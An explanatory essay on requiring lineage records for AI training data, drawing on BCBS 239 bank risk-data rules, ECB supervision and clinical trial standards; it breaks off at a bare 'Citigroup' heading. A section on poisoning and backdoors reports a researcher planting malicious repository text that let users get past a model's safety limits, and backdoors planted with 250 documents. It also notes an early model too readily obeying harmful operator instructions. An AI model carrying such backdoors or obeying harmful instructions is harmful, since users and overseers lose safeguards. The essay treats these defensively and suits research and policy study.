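# Training data lineage requirements for AI, modelled on bank and clinical trial data rules

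## What is data lineage, and why ask for it in AI training?

Data lineage is a record of where a piece of data came from and each step that moved or changed it before its use. Large banks keep it for the figures in their risk reports because their supervisors expect it, and companies that test new drugs keep it for their trial results because drug regulators inspect for it. AI developers work with far larger and messier data, and since at least 2018 a scattered group of researchers has proposed that developers keep comparable records.

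The three fields differ in how they trace data to its source. If a supervisor asks where a number in a bank's credit risk report came from, the bank should be able to trace it back to the loan contracts, through each system that added up or converted it. The European Central Bank (ECB) included a "data lineage" exercise for credit risk in a review of 25 large banks that it launched in 2016. If an inspector asks where a blood pressure reading in a drug trial came from, the sponsor (the company or institution that takes responsibility for starting and running the trial) should be able to produce the patient's chart, showing when the reading was taken and who took it.

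It can be hard for an AI developer to tell which documents taught its model something false. In 2025 Anthropic had to work this out for its own model, Claude Opus 4. An early version sometimes mentioned "Jones Foods", a chicken company supposedly involved in its training. Anthropic had invented the company for an earlier experiment. In the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, Anthropic attributed the error to about 150,000 published transcripts of that experiment. These had ended up in the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, without the instructions that explained the fiction. This case was unusually easy to trace, because Anthropic recognised its own made-up story and the transcripts had an unusual format, but it still said only that it believed they were the cause.

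Outsiders have a much harder time tracing a model's output to its training data. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, looked for the source of "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that had appeared in 22 papers. It seems to have originated when scanning software joined words from neighbouring columns in two articles from the 1950s. A mistranslation from Farsi probably helped spread it later. The researchers gave several models fragments of the old articles. GPT-3 repeatedly completed them with the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. Using public information about each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the term most likely entered through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They had to infer this by elimination because OpenAI does not let anyone inspect its training data.

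### Traceable and still false

Provenance is the part of lineage that covers the data's origin, including who or what produced it, when, and under what terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses provenance as the wider term, covering lineage, ownership and legal rights. The rest of lineage covers how the data was moved and transformed. The ECB's version for banks, as quoted by the software vendor Solidatus, covers these steps "end to end, from data capture to reporting". An audit trail is narrower than lineage. It is an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and of the record's previous contents. Data integrity means that data is complete and free from unauthorised change.

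None of these makes data accurate. Suppose a nurse uses a blood pressure cuff that reads 15 points low, and writes 125 in the chart for a patient whose real figure is 140. A clerk types 125 into the trial database, and the statistician's software includes it in an average. Every copy matches, everyone's name is in the log, and nobody has tampered with anything, but the reading is still wrong.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a milder example from a real dataset, a public file of 303 heart patients from the Cleveland Clinic in which six cells were blank. Its pipeline fills each blank with the most common value in the column. Completeness rises from 99.9% to 100%, but six cells now hold values that the clinic never recorded. Lineage helps here because a record of that step lets a later user find out how the blanks were filled.

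Lineage records can trace a change only through links that someone recorded. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) describes a small constructed test in which the experimenters made six amendments to written policies that training data depended on. Lineage records narrowed the search for out-of-date material from 120 possible pairings of amendment and item to 56, which included all 40 that needed replacing. The experimenters then deleted one important link per amendment. All six packages of records still passed the check on their chain of custody, but all six failed a separate check of their content against the new policies. Checking the records alone can therefore miss a gap in them.

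### Where training data loses its history

Most pretraining text starts with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk. Common Crawl supplied sixty percent of the training data for GPT-3, according to *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). Common Crawl keeps each page's address and the time of download, which is a fair start, but it holds little else about the page. From the start, it is mostly unknown who wrote the text, on what terms, and whether they copied it from somewhere else. Data from other sources comes with different records. For Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic lists data from the public internet, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data it generated itself.

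Software then extracts plain text from pages and scans, the kind of step that produced "vegetative electron microscopy". Next, the text goes through filters, some of which are simple rules and others models that score a document's quality or screen out illegal material. A document stays in because a particular version of a filter gave it a high enough score. Unless the developer logs both the version and the score, nobody can later reconstruct why that document was kept and another was removed.

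Deduplication removes repeated text. If forty sites carry the same article, the software keeps one copy, which may well be a repost, and deletes the other thirty-nine, usually without recording how many there were.

After that the developer mixes the sources in chosen proportions. Longpre and colleagues find the documentation problem especially severe in "datasets-of-datasets", collections of hundreds of smaller sets whose compilers often neglect or lose the original provenance. Each repackaging makes the problem worse. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute AI2, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, found that Llama had still shaped some of OLMo 3's training data. The fine-tuning data included prompts from the dataset OpenThoughts3, which had taken some of its prompts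 from another dataset, Big-Math, and Llama 3.1 had rewritten those.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset that shapes how a model behaves. People or other models write or rank the examples. Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data, and its history includes the history of the model that wrote it. If that model is closed, the data's history can't be traced past it. This is common. Hong and colleagues examined 15 model families and found that 14 had some closed upstream models.

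Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a developer to list every item, yet data still goes missing. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 too readily obeyed harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Anthropic investigated and found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such instructions, though it doubts that the omission was the only cause. A developer can easily catch this kind of omission by comparing a list of the data it meant to include with a list of what it used.

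Working by hand from published documents, Hong and colleagues also recorded 1,161 distinct models, datasets, benchmarks and other sources behind the 15 families, and 2,778 links between them. Some sources were nine steps back from the finished model. OLMo 3 alone had 681 items and 1,357 links. All but one of the maps included links from unnamed sources, even for models whose developers describe them as fully open. The counts are probably too low, because the researchers used a single document per item. They also cover only what developers publish, so they don't measure the quality of private records.

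### Poisoning and backdoors

The errors described so far were accidental, but data poisoning is deliberate. An attacker plants or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

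Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety limits. An attacker may not need much text, because Anthropic researchers have planted backdoors in experimental models with just 250 documents. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that any large dataset may contain adversarial content.

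### The proposal and its sources

A lineage duty for AI would, roughly, require developers to record the origin of all data that enters pretraining or fine-tuning and each later step in its handling, and to produce that record when a regulator asks. Publishing the record would be an additional requirement.

Parts of the idea are fairly old for the field. *FactSheets* (2018) proposed that suppliers of AI services complete a declaration with a "Lineage" section listing the datasets used to train the service, in case a third party has to audit it after some harm. Longpre and colleagues went further and want regulators to "set and enforce minimum standards for data provenance" for major developers. They say the records should cover every kind of data, be verifiable, be structured so that software can search them, adapt to new requirements, and still credit the original sources after others have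 repackaged the data. Hong and colleagues would extend transparency requirements beyond the training set to everything upstream of it.

Banerjee and Aarne approach data lineage from a security perspective and are more specific about what to record: a stable web address and a timestamp for pretraining data, the name of the generating model for each synthetic sample, and a log of every filter and transformation. But they want NIST, the US standards agency, to put this into voluntary frameworks. Official advice is also voluntary. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security* (2025). According to a summary by Cyber Exchange (2025), in *National Cyber Security Centre*, the first of its ten recommendations is to use reliable sources and track provenance in a cryptographically signed database, so that later tampering can be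 detected.

Hardly anyone in this literature uses the rules for banks or drug trials as a model for AI training data. Longpre and colleagues draw on the consortium that sets web standards and the EU's law on social media platforms. Those who mention banks are mostly writing about the banks' own AI. *Ontology drift is a challenge for explainable data governance* (2021) treats BCBS 239, the Basel Committee's 2013 principles on how large banks gather and report risk data, as a source of requirements for explainable AI. Two commercial pieces, ADVISORI's *The EU AI Act for Banks* and Moody's *BCBS 239 in the agentic AI era*, suggest that banks reuse their BCBS 239 work when they adopt AI. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2025) does borrow from financial supervision to govern training data in general, but it borrows the risk limit, under which regulators cap how much risky data may go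 into the mixture and the developer chooses freely below the cap.

Comparisons with clinical trial rules are rarer still. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for proving that a published dataset is unaltered, and maps it to ALCOA, the standard that records be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. It says the method supports a validated quality system but cannot replace one. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) calls for training datasets that can be traced to original source data, but only for models used in drug trials. None of these works proposes that developers of general-purpose models meet the bank or trial rules as they stand.

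### What supporters want from it, and what critics say

Supporters want the records for different purposes, which are not always compatible. For security, lineage would let a developer that finds one poisoned document look up what else came from the same source. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that NIST lists attestation of data provenance and integrity, a formal assurance of where data came from and that nobody has altered it, among the defences against targeted poisoning. For accountability, the records would help establish which company in a long chain introduced a fault. Developers would also benefit, since better records help them pick good data and keep stray model output out of the next training run.

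Copyright owners want to know whether their works are in the training data. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that US courts have yet to settle whether training on copyrighted material is lawful. Longpre and colleagues point out that an infringement claim depends on access to the protected work, which makes a list of training data valuable evidence. An author would want that list made public, but a security team would want at least part of the record kept confidential because, as Banerjee and Aarne argue, an attacker who understands the filters can write poisoned data that passes them.

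The obvious objection to requiring data lineage is the extra work, and its proponents raise this themselves. Longpre and colleagues worry that an overly onerous standard would burden small developers and so help large ones. The most accurate dataset catalogue they reviewed depends on expert labour, which limits its size. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their measures slow engineers down. They also expect major storage problems from keeping a full record of the training run, with the model's state saved at every step, but a list of the data is much smaller.

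Secrecy is another objection. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) observes that providers have commercial and legal reasons to keep lineage secret. Competitors would value a model's data recipe, and a candid list of sources may invite lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers that disclose, and aggregate statistics where confidentiality is justified. The secrecy objection is strongest against publishing lineage. Bank supervisors routinely see records that are never made public, and AI inspectors could do the same.

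The doubt about security is harder to answer. A poisoned web page still has a valid address and timestamp. Banerjee and Aarne cite poisoning techniques that evade defenders who know exactly what the attack is meant to achieve. Yalta and Yalta note that lineage tracking can satisfy a procedure without reducing the risk in the data, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a poor standard could create a false sense of security. These objections weigh heavily against relying on lineage to detect poisoning, but less against using it to investigate a problem that someone has already noticed.

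*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes the broader claim that lineage is natural for models built on numerical records but not for models built on language. The paper raises the question of how anyone can validate a model whose training corpus is the written internet. That question combines two separate tasks. A developer can record which pages went into training, at some expense, but showing which of those pages shaped a particular answer is much harder.

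## What do the bank rules on risk data require?

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not work out quickly or accurately how much they stood to lose if a large borrower or a whole industry failed. A big bank is usually a group of companies, and several of them may lend to the same property developer. Each loan can look modest to the office that made it. The bank can see the danger only by adding the loans together, which many banks couldn't do across the whole group.

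Bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards through the Basel Committee. The Committee responded to this failure with its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), which bankers call BCBS 239 after its number in the Committee's publications. The principles applied first to global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system. Banks on the official G-SIB lists of 2011 and 2012 had until January 2016 to comply, and banks that joined later got three years. The Committee also urged national supervisors to apply the principles to banks that matter mainly within one country.

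The 14 principles fall into four groups. Principles 1 and 2 cover governance and infrastructure. The board has to oversee risk data, and the bank's systems have to work in a crisis as well as in normal times. Principles 3 to 6 cover aggregation, which means gathering and combining risk data. The combined data should be accurate, complete and up to date, and the bank should be able to answer unexpected questions, such as how much it has at stake in a given list of countries on a given date. Principles 7 to 11 cover reports to the board and senior managers, including how clear and frequent they should be and who should receive them. Principles 12 to 14 are for supervisors, who should check that banks comply, make them fix problems, and cooperate with supervisors in other countries.

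The Basel Committee said it believed that the long-term benefits would outweigh the costs, but it gave no figures. It also worried that banks would put the work off as memories of the crisis faded, because they would have to pay early and benefit late. The benefits are still hard to measure. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), which sets out what the ECB expects from the large euro-area banks it supervises, says that hardly anyone systematically records the losses that bad data causes.

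### The parts that force banks to trace data

Several paragraphs of BCBS 239 are very hard to satisfy unless a bank can trace its figures to their sources, although the word "lineage" does not appear in the document.

Under paragraph 33, a bank should use single identifiers or a common naming scheme across the whole group for its customers, accounts, trading partners and legal entities. If a company has one loan from the London office as customer 4471 and another from Milan as B-90, nobody can add up the two loans until someone has recorded that both identifiers belong to the same company. The bank should also keep metadata, which is information about the data, such as what a field means and what format it has. The Committee doesn't insist on one data model for the whole bank, but a bank with several needs robust automatic checks between them. A bank also needs a dictionary, so that a word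 like "default" means the same thing in every office.

Under paragraph 36, controls on risk data should be as robust as those on accounting data. This is a demanding standard, because a bank's accounts have to satisfy auditors every year. The bank should reconcile its risk data with its sources, including the accounts where appropriate. The Committee defines reconciling as comparing two sets of items and explaining any differences. The bank should also "strive towards" a single authoritative source for each type of risk, so that two departments don't give the board different totals. That wording is softer than the rest, and a bank with a dozen old systems could spend a long time working towards a single source.

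Under paragraph 39, supervisors expect banks to document and explain every process they use to combine risk data, whether automated or manual. The paragraph singles out manual workarounds, such as when an employee exports a table to a spreadsheet, corrects some entries by hand and pastes the result into a report. Anyone tracing a number back from that report can get no further than the spreadsheet, so the bank has to explain why the workaround is appropriate, how much the accuracy of the final figures depends on it, and what it will do to reduce the impact. The ECB adds interim controls, such as a second person's check and an audit trail of every change, which stay in place until the bank moves any step that materially affects data quality into a system that keeps its own audit trail.

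Paragraph 29 requires independent validation of these processes by staff who don't run them and who understand IT, data and reporting. This validation should be separate from internal audit. The ECB says validators should examine lineage, among other things, and expects internal audit to review the validators.

Under paragraph 19, all the principles also apply to processes that a bank outsources. The Committee acknowledged that some outsourcing contracts ran past 2016 and might justify flexibility on the deadline.

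Paragraph 23 gives banks their main relief from these requirements, an exception for immaterial information. A bank may leave information out of a report only in exceptional cases, and only if the information would not have changed a decision by the board or senior managers. Materiality doesn't depend on size alone. A small line of business in complex derivatives may be material because it is growing fast or because the losses could far exceed the sums now on the books. The bank judges materiality itself, but it has to be able to explain each omission to its supervisor.

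The Committee defines accuracy as how close a record is to the true value it represents, so BCBS 239 requires more than an orderly audit trail. But most of the checks it describes compare one record with another, so they can miss a value that was wrong from the start, like the reading from the faulty blood pressure cuff. The principles address this mainly by assigning data owners on the business side, whose duties include ensuring that the front office enters data correctly and keeps it current.

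### How the ECB turned this into a duty of lineage

Supervisors attached the word "lineage" to these requirements later. The ECB was already testing it in its 2016 review, and in the 2024 Guide it defined lineage as "information about the movement and transformation of data from front (capture) to end". The ECB gives six things that lineage should enable a bank to do:

1. judge whether its quality controls are sufficient and sit at the right points in the data's route;
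2. see how definitions used in different parts of the bank connect;
3. make sure that a field still matches the reporting definition after a system has loaded or transformed it;
4. find the data it needs for a one-off request;
5. trace a data error back to its source in good time;
6. let validators, including external ones, follow the data.

Most of these are useful before anything goes wrong. For instance, a bank that maps how its data moves may find that it checks a field carefully on entry but never again, even though three later programs change it.

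The definition starts at capture, when data first enters the bank's systems. This is a reasonable place to start for a loan, because the bank signed the contract and keeps it on file. It is less satisfactory for data the bank buys, such as market prices or credit ratings, because their earlier history lies outside the bank. The ECB expects banks to reconcile data from external sources periodically.

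The ECB asks banks for complete, up-to-date lineage "on data attribute level" only for their key risk indicators and the critical data elements behind them. Each bank first identifies its key risk indicators, which are the figures it uses to watch its main risks, such as the share of its loans in default. It then identifies the critical data elements, which are the data that go into calculating each indicator and have a direct or significant effect on the result. For the bank's exposure to one company, these would include the amount owed, the currency and the borrower's identity, but not the loan officer's telephone number. In practice an attribute is often a column in a table, so the lineage shows which column in one system feeds which column in the next, and what happens to the values on the way. To follow one loan along that route, an analyst also needs the shared identifiers of paragraph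 33.

The limit exists mostly because tracing every field would take too much work. A large bank has a vast number of fields in many systems, its programmers keep changing them, and each change can put the lineage out of date. Tracing a field that affects no important figure would take effort without improving any decision. The ECB describes this as proportionality, meaning that implementation choices should be fit for purpose and concentrate on the information needed to run the bank and manage its risks.

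Banks have argued with the ECB over how much lineage the rules require. The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* records 308 comments on the draft Guide, including questions about how granular lineage had to be. The Association of German Banks (2026) argues that even along one chain of data, not every element needs the same detail or degree of automation. It wants banks to introduce lineage in phases, starting with the data that matters most to managers and supervisors. It also complains that differing interpretations of scope and lineage add to the work.

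The complaint about cost is fair, but the flexibility also gives a bank a reason to keep its list of key indicators short, because the bank decides what goes on the list and each addition means more work. The ECB counters this by setting a minimum scope, which should cover internal risk reports used in decisions, published financial reports, and reports to supervisors. That is wider than BCBS 239, which applied to risk management and only suggested that banks might benefit from using the principles for financial and supervisory reporting too. Di Maria, Frasca and Girardi (2026), who all work for the Italian bank UniCredit, also conclude in *Bridging RDARR and credit risk models* that the ECB has broadened the scope of the 2013 principles.

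The boundary may soon move again, because the ECB (2026) announced in June 2026 that it was revising the Guide, mainly to clarify its scope and its expectations for banks' data architecture, which includes lineage. It expected to publish the new version in the fourth quarter of that year.

### One borrower, three loans

The Basel Committee names the total exposure to a large corporate borrower first among the critical risks that a bank must be able to add up rapidly in a crisis. An invented example shows what this involves. A bank has a limit of €500 million on lending to any one corporate group, and three of its offices have made these loans:

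| Office | Loan | Borrower named in the contract | Value in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | €200 million | Calder Freight | €200 million |
| London | £150 million | Calder Freight | €180 million |
| New York | $150 million | Tern Leasing | €135 million |

Each office enters its loan in its own system, with the amount, the currency and a customer number. Every night a program converts the amounts into euros, here at €1.20 to the pound and €0.90 to the dollar. A second program looks up each customer number in a matching table, which shows which customers belong to the same corporate group. It then adds up the group's loans, and the total goes into the board's risk report, next to the limit.

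In March, Calder Freight buys Tern Leasing, and nobody updates the matching table. The June report therefore shows an exposure to Calder of €380 million, well below the limit, when the true figure is €515 million, above it.

In July a loan officer in New York who knows about the takeover questions the number. An analyst starts at the board report and works backwards. The €380 million is the sum of two entries, €200 million and €180 million. The matching table lists only two customer numbers for Calder's group, and that entry was last changed before March. The analyst then checks the conversion step against the day's exchange rates in the log, and £150 million at €1.20 does come to €180 million. Tern's loan is in the New York system with the right amount and customer number, and the conversion program correctly converted it to €135 million. The loan data and the conversion are therefore correct,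 and the fault is in the matching table.

The table's owner adds Tern to the group. The analyst can now follow the lineage in the other direction, from the table to every other report that uses it, and may find that the list of the bank's ten largest borrowers is wrong too. Under the ECB's Guide, the bank should then record the problem in a register of data quality issues, with its cause, severity, a repair deadline and evidence that the repair worked.

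Reconciliation with the accounts could easily have missed this error, because Tern's loan was in both the accounts and the risk system, so the totals agreed. The risk system had filed the loan under a separate borrower. Lineage alone would not have revealed the error either, since every program worked as designed. Someone who knew about the takeover had to suspect a mistake first. The analyst could then use lineage to find the cause by checking a few recorded steps, instead of asking three offices and two software teams what they had done.

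### Data behind the banks' own models

Banks also use statistical models to measure risk. A bank might fit a model to the records of thousands of past borrowers and use it to estimate how likely a new borrower is to default. With the supervisor's permission, some banks use such estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold, meaning the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. If the old records leave out many defaults, the model will underestimate the risk and the bank will hold too little capital.

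BCBS 239 and the ECB's Guide both cover the data used to develop risk models. Under paragraph 17 of BCBS 239, the principles apply to all key internal risk models. Section 3.2 of the ECB's Guide is more explicit and includes both the input data for developing a model and the model's estimates. The ECB also expects banks to reconcile model development data periodically with its sources. It asks for column-by-column lineage only for risk indicators and their critical data elements, not for a separate history of every old loan in the development data.

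Part of this is binding law for models that set capital requirements. EU rules govern the quality of the main data, particularly the records of past defaults and losses, and how the bank documents that data. Banks therefore already have a duty to account for the data behind these models, although the models are far smaller than a language model and the bank usually collected much of the data itself.

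### What supervisors can do, and on what authority

The Basel Committee and the ECB describe a range of tools, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most severe:

- a letter urging improvement, like the one that the ECB sent in 2019 to all the large banks it supervises directly;
- a sudden request for figures on a particular risk, with a short deadline, to test whether the bank can produce them;
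- a report on data governance and data quality, with answers that at least one board member has to sign;
- an on-site inspection, or a review by outside experts;
- a formal requirement to fix specific weaknesses, with a date for each stage;
- limits on the risks the bank takes or on its growth, or conditions on a new business or acquisition until the bank can handle the data;
- a capital add-on, which obliges the bank to hold more capital than it otherwise would and so makes weak data expensive;
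- sanctions and, in severe cases, the removal of board members.

The ECB expects each bank to put one or two members of its management in charge of carrying out the data framework, while the board as a whole stays accountable. When the European Banking Federation asked what a "reasonably short time frame" for fixing faults meant, the ECB replied that it would decide case by case, depending on how severe and persistent the weakness was.

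The binding rule in the EU is a directive, which each country has written into its own law. It requires banks to have effective processes to identify, manage, monitor and report their risks. The ECB uses BCBS 239 as a benchmark of good practice when it judges whether a bank has such processes. BCBS 239 is not binding law everywhere, and neither is the Guide, since the ECB states that its guides create no new legal obligations. The ECB escalates a case on the grounds that the bank has broken the underlying law or missed a requirement that the ECB addressed to it.

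The national laws vary in how directly they deal with data. Spain's central bank has a specific provision on data aggregation and risk reporting, while for Estonia the ECB lists only articles of the general act on credit institutions. Outside Europe, India's central bank, the RBI, published draft rules in July 2026 that cover banks and many other lenders. According to *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026), the draft would require a board-level data committee and a single source of truth for data elements. It would also make named people responsible for data, as the title of Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026) indicates.

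## How well have banks complied?

Most of the world's largest banks missed their deadline, and few have complied fully. The first banks designated as globally systemically important had until January 2016. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on banks' implementation of the principles* (2017) described their compliance as "unsatisfactory", and only one bank had fully complied. By June 2022, two of 31 had.

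### The grades since 2016

The Basel Committee's progress reports rely on national supervisors, who grade each bank on each principle:

- 4 means that the bank fully complies;
- 3 means that it largely complies and has only minor work left;
- 2 means that it is materially non-compliant and has significant work left;
- 1 means that it has not adopted the principle.

The grades cover the 11 principles addressed to banks. A bank counts as fully compliant only if it gets a 4 on all of them.

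| Position assessed | Report published | Fully compliant banks |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | March 2017 | 1 |
| 2017 | June 2018 | 3 |
| End of 2018 | April 2020 | 0 of 34 |
| June 2022 | November 2023 | 2 of 31 |

The fall from three banks to none probably doesn't mean those banks' data got worse. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) attributes it partly to banks widening their projects and doing closer analysis, which turns up more faults. Some supervisors had also refined their expectations. In the same round, the average grade rose on every principle, and no bank got a 1 on any principle.

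Banks were too optimistic about when they would finish. In that round, 23 of 34 expected to finish in 2020 or earlier. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) then found only two fully compliant banks, and no principle that every bank had met. Average grades were higher than in 2017, but the changes since 2019 were mixed. Average grades fell for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports, and one bank dropped to a 1 on governance. The Committee thinks tougher inspections and faults that came to light during the pandemic may explain some of this.

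The same results look much better under a less strict test. Supervisors gave most banks a 3 or a 4 across the principles, meaning they thought the banks had at most minor work left. "Two out of 31" is accurate, but quoted alone it makes the banks sound worse than their supervisors thought they were.

Neither figure measures how many banks can trace their data, because lineage is not graded separately. The closest measure is the grade for Principle 2, which covers data architecture and IT. Nine banks were materially non-compliant with that principle at the end of 2018. By 2022 more banks had a grade of 4 on it, but the Committee reported, without giving a number, that several banks still lacked complete lineage and common definitions, which made it harder to harmonise their systems and find faulty data.

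### What the ECB found inside banks

The ECB has examined compliance more closely, including at many banks that are not G-SIBs. None of the 25 banks in its review launched in 2016 had fully implemented the principles. Some needed 40 working days or more to produce a monthly risk report. At 40 days, the board would see the end-of-January position in the last week of March.

Between 2022 and 2024 the ECB sent inspectors to about a third of the banks it supervises directly. The ECB's *Sound risk data reporting* (2025) lists the main findings from the first of these visits. Lineage was insufficient, and banks had given responsibility for data to the wrong people. Staff repeatedly corrected the same errors by hand because nobody fixed them at the source. Some of the manual workarounds relied on undocumented tools that employees had built themselves. The ECB doesn't say how many banks had each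 fault.

A separate set of reviews in 2024 covered a representative sample of banks. All had a formal framework for governing data, but many of the frameworks had gaps. Some banks had no clear test for which subsidiaries to include, and others had a test but still left subsidiaries out. Some omitted reports that managers used for important decisions. Many frameworks did not cover the whole route from data capture to the final report, which lineage is supposed to record. Banks also repeatedly failed to give a credible date for finishing the work.

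The ECB's later assessments are similar. In November 2025, the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) called progress slow and reported that the average score for risk data had not improved in a year. In its annual report the following March, the ECB (2026) again found insufficient progress during 2025, but gradual gains over three years. Senior managers had taken charge of the work, and banks had made important progress in fixing faults found in earlier inspections. The remaining weaknesses included data architecture and IT. The gains are compatible with slow overall progress, since a bank can put an executive in charge within weeks but may need years to replace a system.

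The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), published in November 2026, focus on banks' financial and operational resilience, according to the accompanying announcement (ECB, 2026). The previous year's priorities covered risk data under operational resilience. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and poor scores at nearly three-quarters. Those figures cover computer security and IT in general, so they don't measure lineage.

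### Old systems and manual work

Large banks run many old computer systems that weren't designed to work together, and mergers add more. The projects to fix this also depend on each other. To retire an old loan system, for example, a bank first has to move the loans to a new one. That requires agreed definitions for every field, which the finance department may be changing for its own project. If one project is late, the others have to wait. The Basel Committee found in 2023 that several banks had failed to work out how complex and interdependent their projects were.

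Lineage is especially hard to maintain. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a newsletter based on meetings with supervisors and banks, attributes this to old systems, scattered data and constant changes in the lineage itself. Banks also have trouble finding suitable software, and both drawing up the lineage and maintaining it take a lot of resources. Any change to a system can put the lineage out of date, so maintaining it is a permanent cost that a one-off project budget won't cover.

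In 2023 banks told supervisors that new technology could discover data flows, document them and keep lineage current. The Committee replied that many banks still lacked the good data that any such project needs. In January 2026 it described the use of AI for combining risk data as promising but still at an early stage.

Manual work survives partly because it is quicker in the short run. An employee can correct a wrong entry in a spreadsheet in a few minutes, though the same correction will be needed again next month. Repairing the source system may require a budget, a developer and several rounds of testing. Banks can rely on manual corrections for years in quiet times, but these work badly in a crisis, when managers and supervisors want unfamiliar figures quickly. During the pandemic and other recent shocks, some banks could not adapt their reporting to supervisors' requests and went back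 to manual methods. The Committee doubted that they could keep this up through a long downturn.

The 2020 report accepts manual steps if a bank controls them properly, but notes that they become less effective as a risk gets more complex or changes faster. A spreadsheet may be good enough for a stable book of home loans but inadequate for a trading desk.

### Boards, and banks grading themselves

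The 2023 report says that many banks' programmes were "underfunded, limited in scope" and received too little attention from boards and senior managers. This is understandable, because a board can show customers a new mobile app, while the best result of spending on lineage may be that a mistake is avoided.

The Committee describes one unnamed bank that handled this better. It appointed data owners along the whole route from input to report. Owners answered questions about what their figures meant and had to get any faults fixed. The bank's chief executive chaired a committee that checked progress every month, and the work started with the main global businesses before moving on to smaller subsidiaries. According to the Committee, data management and data quality monitoring both improved. Supervisors chose this case as an illustration, so it can't prove that the method works generally, but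 it shows that a large bank can make named people responsible for data from end to end.

Banks tended to view their own compliance more favourably than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant for several rounds of assessment while still running multi-year programmes to repair faults throughout their data. Most of these banks had read the principles narrowly and treated their wider data problems as a separate matter, so they could honestly report full compliance.

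Banks seem to have been more candid in the ECB's 2024 exercise, in which the 105 participants generally did not claim to meet all of the ECB's expectations. Their management had to sign a formal report on data quality, which may have encouraged honesty. But the signature may have had little to do with the change, since the ECB also asked different questions of a different group of banks, and by then it had published a detailed Guide that banks could measure themselves against.

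Some of the delay is easier to justify. Banks bought other firms, launched products and took on new kinds of risk, all of which changed the data they had to combine. Many also extended their programmes from risk reports to financial and supervisory reports. A bank that does this will finish later than one that does only the minimum, but it may well end up with better data.

### Supervisors who mostly wrote letters

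Supervisors also let the problem continue. The 2022 assessment found that they usually responded to weak risk data by sending a follow-up letter or ordering the bank to commission an independent review. They very rarely limited a bank's business, restricted its payments to shareholders or made it hold more capital, "despite the lack of progress by several banks", as the Committee put it. Not every country had made the principles a legal requirement. The Committee's reports keep individual grades anonymous, so shareholders and customers can't put pressure on the worst performers.

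The Committee has asked supervisors to be more forceful. In December 2024 the ECB approved a plan that covers every bank it supervises directly. Each bank with shortcomings must commit to a timetable with interim milestones. If a bank falls behind, the ECB can impose binding requirements, then penalties that recur until the bank complies.

The ECB had already used binding decisions to push banks to manage climate risk better. In 2022 almost 80% of banks had only basic practices for managing it, or none. Over the next two years the ECB issued 37 binding decisions, 31 of which threatened penalties that would build up daily after a missed deadline. Banks complied before the deadline in the vast majority of cases. By 2025 the ECB saw significant progress across the sector.

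This suggests that a firm deadline backed by daily penalties gets results. Climate risk may have been the easier task, however, because much of it involved new analysis and policies. To achieve complete lineage, a bank has to alter systems that process live loans and payments every day, which would remain difficult even if the threat of penalties got the board's attention.

The ECB has also begun to clear its backlog of demands that banks fix problems. Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues (2026) report in *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* that about 12,000 of these demands were open at the end of 2025, roughly 100 for each large bank. They cover every subject and range from trivial to very serious. Under an approach introduced in 2025, a bank can close a minor item itself once it has acted, without sending documents to the ECB. The ECB planned to start a wider review of old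 items in October 2026, to drop or simplify those that matter little and press banks harder on the rest. An ECB speech the same month, *Effective supervision through timely remediation* (2026), also covered the subject.

Concentrating on serious faults makes sense, but the effect on lineage will depend on how supervisors grade the gaps. A missing link in the records looks minor until someone needs to trace data through it. If supervisors rate many such gaps as low-severity, they will be relying on banks' word that the gaps have been fixed, and banks have a history of overrating their data.

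### Citigroup

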